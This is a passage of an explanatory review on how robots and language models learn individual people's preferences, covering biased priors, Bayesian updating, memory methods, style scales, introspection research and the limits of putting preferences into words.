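
Language models get most of their assumptions about people from text. Peng and colleagues note in a footnote to the PLGA paper that most of this text comes from the internet and "does not capture a representative sample of human preferences globally". People who write a lot online, in languages common there, contribute far more of it than others. In some households, it is disrespectful to step over a book. A model trained on little text about this custom may attribute a person's detour around a book to the risk of tripping, and a robot relying on that explanation would then step over a notebook too thin to trip on.

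The text that models are trained on also makes its writers look more rational than they are. Editors remove mistakes and faulty reasoning from books and news articles before publication. Liu and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that this may be why models expect people to be so rational.

Models may also misrepresent people's motives. In *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026), models answered survey questions as simulated people and rated different motives on a six-point scale. The title states the main finding, and the models tested in October 2026 included Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1. This evidence comes only from simulated surveys, but if the same bias affects inferences about behaviour, a model would be slow to suggest that someone walked over a shirt out of anger at the flatmate who left it there.

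Later training does not necessarily correct these assumptions. Companies adjust models using people's ratings of the models' answers, and Jiang and colleagues note that this mainly captures a population's preferences rather than an individual's. Even with a perfectly representative prior, the robot would misread the person who avoids sharp tools, because that person is in the minority. It needs more evidence about them to infer their preferences correctly.

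### Whether more observations outweigh a prior

In theory, enough evidence will correct any prior that gives the right preference some probability. The person who avoids sharp tools will usually walk straight past a laptop, and each time they do, that behaviour is about 19 times as probable under "avoid sharp tools" as under "avoid electronics". The table shows how quickly the probability of "avoid sharp tools" rises.

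| Straight walks past a laptop | Prior of 0.10 | Prior of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.97 | 0.78 |
| 3 | above 0.99 | 0.98 |

Two or three walks are enough to overcome even a strong prior, as long as they pass an object that distinguishes the candidate preferences and the model has proposed the right one.

The calculation also assumes that something carries out the update correctly. Kim, Kovach and colleagues (2026), in *Can an LLM Learn Preferences from Choice Data?*, tested whether language models can do this themselves. They simulated investors who divide a budget between two assets, only one of which will pay out, with equal probability. Each investor has two hidden characteristics. Risk aversion, ρ, makes extra money matter less the more the investor already has. Disappointment aversion, β, gives extra weight to the worse outcome:

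U = u(better outcome) / (2 + β) + (1 − 1 / (2 + β)) · u(worse outcome)

Here u is the value of an amount of money, and its shape depends on ρ. If β is 0, both outcomes have a weight of one half. If β is 0.9, the worse outcome has a weight of 0.66.

The models received up to 125 of an investor's choices and recommended how to divide 25 new budgets. Given no choices, GPT-5 recommended whatever maximised the expected return, so it started by assuming that the investor had neither kind of aversion. For a typical investor (ρ = 0.45 and β = 0.1), five choices were enough to bring the recommendations within 5% of the ideal ones on average. Kim and colleagues calculated which values of ρ and β would explain the recommendations. As the number of choices grew, the estimate of ρ moved towards its true value, but the estimate of β stayed at zero even after 125 choices.

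For this investor, the error matters little, since a β of 0.1 only raises the weight of the worse outcome from 0.50 to 0.52. But GPT-5 also failed to learn most larger values of β, though it improved somewhat at 0.9. Three standard statistical learning methods generally recovered both characteristics from the choices, so the choices contained the necessary information. Claude also learned both for most investors, while Gemini improved mainly for investors with high disappointment aversion.

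GPT-5 seems to have held a prior that the data could not shift, and Kim and colleagues suggest that language models may stay anchored to standard economic assumptions. But GPT-5 may just be bad at fitting this kind of data. After seeing a single choice, it copied the pattern so closely that it sometimes put nearly the whole budget into the more expensive asset, which no sensible investor would do. Either way, giving a language model more examples does not guarantee it will learn from them. It is safer to have the model propose the candidates and a program update their probabilities, as HyperTrace does for chat preferences.

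### Replacing the population with the person's own history

A robot that has been in someone's home for a year could use that person's history as its prior. Two results from chat histories suggest that models can learn to use such histories better than general-purpose models do by default.

Jiang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to keep a written summary of each user. It reads the history in parts and revises the summary after each one:

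Mᵢ = f(Cᵢ, Mᵢ₋₁)

The model reads the user's history one part at a time, combining each part with its old summary to write a new one. It then answers the user's question from the final summary alone. Training rewards the model when its answer fits the user, so it learns to record what will matter later. It answered 55.2% of multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 45.6% for the much larger GPT-5-Chat. Users can also read the summary and correct it.

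*Disentangling Long-Term Memory via Latent Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (Ke, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used the same small model but stored past conversations as numbers instead of text. For each new question, the system gives more weight to conversations that share concepts with the question, even if the wording differs. This raised accuracy on the same benchmark to 62.9%. With histories four times as long, accuracy fell to 51.9%, compared with 41.4% for GPT-5-Chat.

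These figures are averages over all types of preference, so they do not show whether the improvement extends to people who don't fit a stereotype. Jiang and colleagues also trained their model on 18,000 questions about other users from the same simulation. The model may have partly learned how GPT-5 writes hints, which would help less with real people. A new robot also has no history, so it must start from assumptions about people in general.

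A person's history can also become misleading. Someone who avoided electronics because of a toddler may stop doing so once the child is older, but a robot that relies on last year's walks will keep making detours. The lower scores for changed preferences in *HorizonBench* suggest that current models have some difficulty with such updates. Giving recent behaviour more weight would help, but it would also make the robot more likely to mistake one careless walk for a changed preference.

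If a person says one thing and does another, the robot must decide which to trust. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) compared predicting people's choices from their written descriptions of their preferences with predicting them from their earlier choices. When the two predictions disagreed, an AI agent was significantly more likely to follow the written preferences if it used Claude Opus 4.5 than if it used GPT-5.4. The paper suggests that the companies' training methods explain the difference, but a comparison of two models cannot establish this. If the same holds for demonstrations, when a person says "mind the electronics" and then walks straight past a laptop, whether the robot follows the instruction or the demonstration might depend on which company's model it runs.

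## Preferences that are hard to put into words

Even when people mean exactly what they say, their instructions leave out details. For example, "Mind the electronics" does not specify how far a robot should stay from a laptop. The person may know precisely how much room they want, but phrases such as "avoid" and "keep well away" cover a wide range of distances.

Two other difficulties are easy to confuse with this one. First, a person may give a clear reason that is wrong. They may say they go around the drill to protect it, when in fact they dislike cables on the floor. More precise words would help with describing the distance to the laptop, but they would not correct a mistaken reason. Second, some judgements seem to go beyond any list of criteria. Someone may see at once that a table is nicely laid and still be unable to write rules that would let a stranger lay it equally well.

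### What a sentence leaves out

Methods such as CLIPR turn the hidden preference θ into written text m, and the robot acts on the text:

θ → m → behaviour

If two people have different preferences but the same sentence describes both, the robot treats them alike in the same scene. A better language model cannot change this, because its input is identical in both cases. Processing a message cannot add information about its source, a result known in information theory as the data processing inequality.

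As an invented example, suppose people's preferred distances from a laptop are spread evenly between 0.2 and 1.4 metres. The robot's best choice is the middle of whatever range the message leaves open.

| Message | Width of the remaining range | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| "Avoid electronics" | 1.2 m | 30 cm |
| A narrow, medium or wide detour | 0.4 m | 10 cm |
| A distance to the nearest 10 cm | 0.1 m | 2.5 cm |

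A sentence can describe a preference precisely by including numbers, but only if those numbers are known. Few people know that they keep 80 cm from a drill when they walk past it, and a language model cannot reliably give that distance without measurements of their path.

PLGA's query leaves out the movement, but its policy learns from the recorded actions, so it may still leave the right amount of room around another drill. A robot that receives only the sentence has to guess the distance.

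### Force, height and distance

A robot arm wiping a table can press with any force from a light touch to a hard scrub. In *TacStyle*, Robledo, Torres Galaz and colleagues (2026) recorded 30 demonstrations of a simulated arm wiping at five heights, where a lower height means more pressure. A language model labelled the demonstrations as a human annotator might. Its labels included "wipe the surface with firm pressure" for the lowest height and "wipe the surface with firm contact" for the next. A policy trained on these labels has little information to distinguish the two heights.

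TacStyle uses words only to choose a point on a scale, and it learns the scale from the movements. A neural network compresses each demonstration ξ into a single number z. The policy receives z along with the robot's observations and learns to reproduce the demonstrated actions. A penalty makes differences in z proportional to differences in movement:

L_prop = E[ ( |zᵢ − zⱼ| − k · d(ξᵢ, ξⱼ) )² ]

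Here d is the average distance between two recordings at matching time steps. Training also sets the scale factor k. When someone asks for "a bit more pressure", GPT-4o mini receives the current z and a label for each end of the scale, and picks a new z. Only the gentlest and firmest demonstrations need labels.

TacStyle came closest to the target style both on the wiping task and on a real robot arm that folded a T-shirt with a person. Language-conditioned policies, which took the words as direct input, did about as well if they had labels for every style in the data, and worst if they had labels only for the two extremes. Another test gave the request "fold a bit more loosely than before" five times in a row. TacStyle loosened the fold progressively, while the language-conditioned policies soon settled on one tightness, and on a similar one when the requests were for tighter folds.

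The prompt defines "slightly more" as a move of about 10% to 20% of the range. If height changes evenly with z, the simulated arm would move by 0.01 to 0.02 within its range of 0.05 to 0.15. Robledo and colleagues did not test whether users mean that much, since a language model also wrote the test requests. This may not matter much, because a person can repeat the request until the pressure feels right. The restriction to one quantity is more serious. "Wipe firmly but slowly" needs two scales, and if the demonstrations differ in both pressure and speed, a single z has to mix them.

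Policies can also fail on preferences that words describe well enough. *LIBERO-PeRM* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) presents a simulated benchmark with 37 preferences, such as moving faster, staying away from the stove or placing a mug with its handle outward. The policy receives the task and the preference in words. Each run gets a preference score of 0, ¼, ¾ or 1, which counts only if the robot also completes the task.

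| π₀.₅, preferences about motion | Preference score |
|---|---|
| No training on the preferences | 24.4% |
| Trained on demonstrations, same rooms | 85.4% |
| Trained on demonstrations, new room layouts | 43.4% |

Without special training, π₀.₅, a successor to π₀, completed 97.5% of these tasks. Its preference score of 24.4% is what it would get if every successful run scored ¼, so it seems to have done the tasks in its usual way whatever the request. Demonstrations taught it how the words should change its movements, but much of this did not carry over to new layouts.

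All 37 preferences had to be expressible in language and automatically measurable. The benchmark therefore tests how well policies follow stated preferences. Preferences that people can't state would add a further difficulty.

### Whether code solves the problem

A language model can help make up for the imprecision of words by writing code. In ALGAE, for example, words only have to name a quantity, such as the distance to the laptop, and the model's code then computes it. This largely works for distance, height, speed and tilt, which have names and which a robot can measure.

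The form of the function still matters. Suppose a person keeps 80 cm from a drill wherever there is space. A reward that keeps increasing with distance d would always favour more distance, and only a penalty for extra travel would limit the robot's detour. In a room where a wider detour adds little travel, the robot would stay much too far from the drill. The penalty max(0, 0.8 − d) fits this person better because it is zero beyond 80 cm, but it requires a value for the 0.8. ALGAE fits the weights of its features to the demonstrations, but the language model supplies the constants inside the code. A program could fit these constants too, given enough demonstrations at different distances.

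Code helps less when nobody knows what to compute. A person may feel crowded by a robot arm in a way that depends on its height, its speed and whether it approaches from the front. If they can only say that it feels too close, the language model will probably write code that measures only distance.

### Whether people know their own reasons

Asking for a better description helps only if the person knows what they were responding to. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reviews experiments in which people failed to notice what had influenced them. In the best-known one, shoppers judged four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. No one gave position as a reason, and when the researchers suggested it, nearly everyone denied it.

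Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people may have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their choices. When asked for a reason, they rely on common ideas about why people choose things. If so, a person's explanation of a detour, like a language model's, is a plausible guess based on general knowledge. When a robot proposes "avoid electronics" and the person agrees, this may be weaker confirmation than it seems.

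An experiment by Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) shows how readily people explain choices they did not make. Participants saw pairs of photographed faces and pointed to the more attractive one. The experimenter then handed them the photograph and asked why they had chosen it, but in three of the fifteen rounds used sleight of hand to give them the rejected face instead. Participants noticed the swap at once in only 13% of these rounds, and in no more than 26% even including suspicions that came up later. Otherwise they explained the supposed choice, sometimes by pointing to details that only the rejected face had. The researchers called this choice blindness.

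Giving reasons for a preference may also change it. In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) had 49 students taste and rate strawberry jams, and asked some of them to analyse why they felt as they did. The ratings of those who analysed their reasons had an average correlation of 0.11 with experts' ratings, compared with 0.55 for the others. In a second study, 243 students chose college courses, and those who analysed their reasons made choices that agreed less with expert opinion. JoVE's *Thinking Too Much Impairs Decision-Making* gives the usual interpretation, that introspection draws attention to features that stand out but matter little.

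Experts are a questionable standard here, because a student who likes a jam that experts dislike has made no mistake. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) instead asked students how satisfied they were with a poster they had chosen to take home. Some weeks later, those who had thought about their reasons before choosing were less satisfied. If a robot asks "What is your preference?", the person's answer may therefore differ from what they would have shown by acting, and their behaviour may be the better guide.

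Early critics of these findings objected that Nisbett and Wilson had not defined the processes that people supposedly cannot report, and that they had relied on some unsuitable statistics. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical reassessment of the stocking experiment, argues that the experiment does not show introspection to be untrustworthy, because the usual readings mistake what introspection is about. According to the encyclopedia article *Introspection illusion*, Wilson acknowledged in 2002 that the original claims went too far.

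A sensible middle position is to trust what people say during a task more than how they explain it later. *Preliminary Comments Designed to Suspend* contrasts Nisbett and Wilson with Ericsson and Simon, who argued in 1984 that verbal reports are valuable data. Ericsson and Simon mainly meant what people say while solving a problem, not their later explanations. A person who mutters "careful, the drill" while steering the robot is reporting what they are attending to, but they have more room to invent if they explain the detour an hour later.

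The stocking experiment also concerns the causes of people's choices. Shoppers were wrong about why they had picked a pair, but a robot should not learn from them to prefer whatever is on the right. To decide what to do next, the robot can ask whether to go around the laptop, and the person can answer without having to explain their motives.

### Judgements that written criteria do not exhaust

Some things people judge without agreeing on, or even knowing, the rules they use. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, measured how much of such judgements written criteria can capture. They collected 2.8 million texts with 317 million human judgements from seven domains: mathematics, coding, law, academia, journalism, creative writing and humour. The judgements were real ones, such as votes on stories, acceptances of papers and prizes.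 For each of 42 tasks, they compared three models:

- one that receives only the results of programs, such as whether a piece of code passes its tests
- one that also receives a language model's ratings on written criteria, such as whether the rhythm of a story holds when someone reads it aloud
- one that receives the full text as well, and learns from the judgements themselves

They scored the models by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen preferred text above a randomly chosen text that people did not prefer. Guessing gives 0.5. On stories that Reddit users had voted on, eight criteria gave an AUC of 0.607 and 144 criteria gave 0.665. The full model reached 0.792. The share of its advantage over guessing that the criteria capture is

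(0.665 − 0.5) / (0.792 − 0.5) ≈ 0.57

The remaining 43% is the articulability gap, the part of a shared preference that a model trained on examples can predict but written criteria cannot. Its size depends on the subject and on who is judging:

| Judgement | Share that written criteria capture |
|---|---|
| Stories chosen for best-of lists | About 100% |
| Votes on jokes | About 85% |
| Prizes for academic papers | 64% |
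| Acceptance of academic papers | 61% |
| Citations of academic papers | 58% |
| Votes on stories | 57% |

In coding, mathematics, law and journalism, the criteria captured at least 85% overall, though the gap reached 26% in some mathematics tasks and 28% in some coding tasks. Humour was surprisingly easy to put into criteria, and "misdirection/reveal" was among the strongest criteria for jokes. Programs alone captured 13% to 80%, depending on the task.

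A gap like this could simply mean that the researchers had missed some good criteria. They estimated what further searching would add with a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species they have not yet seen. If the last round of searching raised the AUC by G, and a share μ of its proposals were new, the criteria still to be found should add at most about

G · μ / (1 − μ)

For example, if the last round added 0.006 and a third of its proposals were new, further rounds would add about 0.003 in total. This assumes that the most useful criteria tend to turn up early. For the stories, Spangher and colleagues estimated that an endless search would take the criteria only to 0.668.

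They also checked whether better prompts or a better judge would close the gap. Perfecting the prompts added at most 0.05 in any task, and an ideal judge added at most 0.031. Other ways of combining the criteria made no difference, and neither did giving each subgenre its own criteria. Separate criteria would have helped if, for example, fans of horror and romance wanted opposite things.

The full model's lead might also come from cues unrelated to quality, such as the time of day a story appeared. Removing such cues lowered its AUC on stories towards 0.73. Spangher and colleagues still put the gap at 34% to 43%. But if the criteria stay at 0.665 and the full model falls to 0.73, the formula gives only 28%, so their lower figure of 34% holds only if removing the cues also lowers the criteria's score. The gap is probably real, but 43% is best read as an upper estimate.

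Two people compared texts that scored highly with the full model but not on the criteria, and texts where the gap was small. The first group was more often clear, surprising or novel. Naming these qualities does not explain how to recognise them. Another limit is that algorithms found all the criteria, from online rubrics and the data, and an experienced editor might have written better ones.

Relying on criteria can change which option wins. When the two models disagreed about which paper in a group would be cited most, the full model was right 4.4 times as often as the criteria-based model. For story votes, it was right 1.5 times as often. Similarly, a robot might satisfy every line of a written description of a nicely laid table and still produce a table its owner would rearrange.

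The comparison with a robot is limited. Spangher and colleagues studied preferences about texts that many people share. Their model groups personal preference with random noise as something they don't try to predict, whereas a robot in someone's home is trying to learn that person's preferences. The gap tended to grow with the number of people judging (a correlation of 0.46), so one person's preferences might be easier to put into words than a crowd's. But there are fewer ready-made words for describing movement than for describing prose, and nobody has measured the gap for a physical task.

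### Noticing that a feature is missing

A robot can learn a quantity that nobody has named, but first it has to notice that its own list of features is incomplete. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, extended a 2018 method for this. They add a factor β to the exponential choice model:

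P(τ | θ, β) ∝ exp(β · R(τ; θ))

The person almost always picks the best trajectory for their preference θ when β is large, and picks at random when β is 0. The robot estimates θ and β together. If the behaviour looks random under every θ the robot can represent, its estimate of β will be low, which suggests that the person cares about something that none of these θ captures.

Suppose a robot's model includes only route length, and a person keeps making a detour that is 2 units longer than the short route. The probability of each detour is 12% if β is 1 and 45% if β is 0.1. If the two values start out equally likely, the probability that β is 0.1 rises to 79% after one detour, 93% after two and 98% after three. The robot can then stop updating its estimate of the person's preferences and ask for help.

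An erratic person would also produce a low β, even if no feature were missing. Bobu and colleagues also warn that the robot may explain the behaviour fairly well with the wrong feature and treat the rest as noise. If the detour happens to pass a window and the robot's list includes distance to the window, it may conclude with high confidence that the person enjoys the view. This will happen more often as the list grows, and only more varied behaviour can correct it.

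The same idea works for a push on a robot arm. The program calculates the smallest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount, and compares it with the actual push. Suppose the only known feature is the height of the robot's hand above the table, and someone shoves the hand sideways, away from a laptop. The height hardly changes, and a very light push could have changed it as much, so the program infers that the person was correcting something other than height.

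### Teaching a feature by moving the arm

Once the robot detects that a feature is missing, it can ask the person to demonstrate that feature alone. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues introduced this approach in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2020) and developed it further in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022). The person guides the arm from a place where the feature is strong to one where it is weak, without having to name the feature or put a number on it. To teach "too close to the laptop", for example, they start with the arm directly above the laptop and move it away until the distance feels comfortable, then repeat this in other directions.

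Each of these movements, called feature traces, provides many comparisons, because every earlier state should have a higher feature value than every later one. A trace of 31 states gives 465 pairs. A neural network φ learns to get the order right by making the following probability high for each pair:

P(s before s′) = exp(φ(s)) / (exp(φ(s)) + exp(φ(s′)))

A second term in the training gives all starting points similar values and does the same for all end points. The robot then adds φ to its list and works out φ's weight from the original correction.

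With a real robot arm, the network learned the distance to the table or to a laptop fairly well from four traces. It needed more traces to learn a more complicated feature, which discouraged the arm from passing over or between two objects, and learned it less accurately. The network had trouble with spurious correlations when it received both positions and orientations, so the researchers trained it on one or the other.

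Twelve people also taught three features in a simulator, with ten traces for each. Their features were far better than random ones and not significantly worse than those the researchers taught (p = 0.096). However, the study was small enough to have missed a real difference, and all the participants had a technical background. When experts taught the missing feature separately, the resulting rewards carried over to new positions better than rewards a neural network learned directly from full demonstrations. Results with features from novices were less clear.

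Feature traces work well for quantities that words describe only roughly, but they help much less if people are mistaken about their reasons. Bobu and colleagues assume that someone who has just corrected the robot knows which aspect they were correcting, and the psychology experiments give some reason to doubt this. A person who believes they care about the laptop will teach the robot the distance to the laptop, even if they are actually bothered by the cable beside it.

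Judging similarity takes less insight. In *SIRL*, a 2023 method by Bobu, Liu and colleagues, the person sees three trajectories and picks the two that are most alike. A network learns to represent trajectories so that similar ones lie close together, and the robot later learns the person's reward in this representation. Suppose one walk passes 30 cm from the drill on the left, another 35 cm from it on the right, and a third a metre from it on the left. Someone who pairs the first two shows that distance matters more to them than side. They do not have to explain the pairing, but they may pair walks by a feature irrelevant to what they want.

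Robledo and colleagues mention another alternative, selecting a style through an interface. This allows more precise control than a sentence, but they consider language more intuitive. TacStyle's learned scale would suit either method, since a person could set z with a slider instead of asking a language model to set it. The slider would also work for a style that has no name, provided the demonstrations vary in it.

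### Putting a learned preference back into words

A preference learned from examples is stored as numbers inside a network, so it is hard for the person who holds it to inspect. Some recent methods therefore learn from choices first and describe the result in words afterwards. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (2025) does this with people's choices between chatbot answers. It finds features on which the answers differ, such as emoji use, describes them in words and measures how each affects the choice. Giving each person their own weights on the more subjective features improved predictions of what that person would choose.

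In *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026), a language model lists reasons for choosing each option in many pairs, then condenses them into ten or fifteen named dimensions that might matter, such as "emotional depth" for films. The model then compares options on each dimension, and a program uses these comparisons to find the matching direction in the numerical representation of the options. A person's preferences are represented by one weight per dimension, estimated from their choices.

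The researchers tested this with 450 people who judged moral dilemmas and 449 who chose films. Each person made 20 choices. The first row of the table compares ten named dimensions with ten random ones. In the other two rows, participants also corrected the model's conclusions about them, and the table compares the results with those from the named dimensions alone.

| Change in prediction accuracy, in percentage points | Moral dilemmas | Films |
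|---|---|---|
| Named instead of random dimensions | +8.1 | +6.8 |
| Participants keep or remove each conclusion | +4.5 | −0.7 |
| Participants adjust each conclusion on a five-step scale | +2.3 | +2.6 |

Words therefore help narrow down what a few choices might mean, much as candidate preferences help narrow down what a few walks might mean. The ten named dimensions also predicted choices at least about as well as the ten dimensions that account for the most variation among the options.

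It is less clear how much of people's preferences the words leave out. The named dimensions cover only 14% to 17% of the variation among dilemmas, films and wines, and 6% of the variation among chatbot answers. These figures do not measure what the words miss about preferences, because much of the remaining variation may be irrelevant to anyone's choice. A comparison with a model that used the whole representation and had far more choices per person would give a better estimate, but the main experiments compared only models with ten dimensions.

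Participants preferred the summaries that included their own corrections, even where the corrections did not help. In the film study, keeping or removing conclusions did not improve accuracy, but people still preferred the resulting description of their taste (p < 0.0001).
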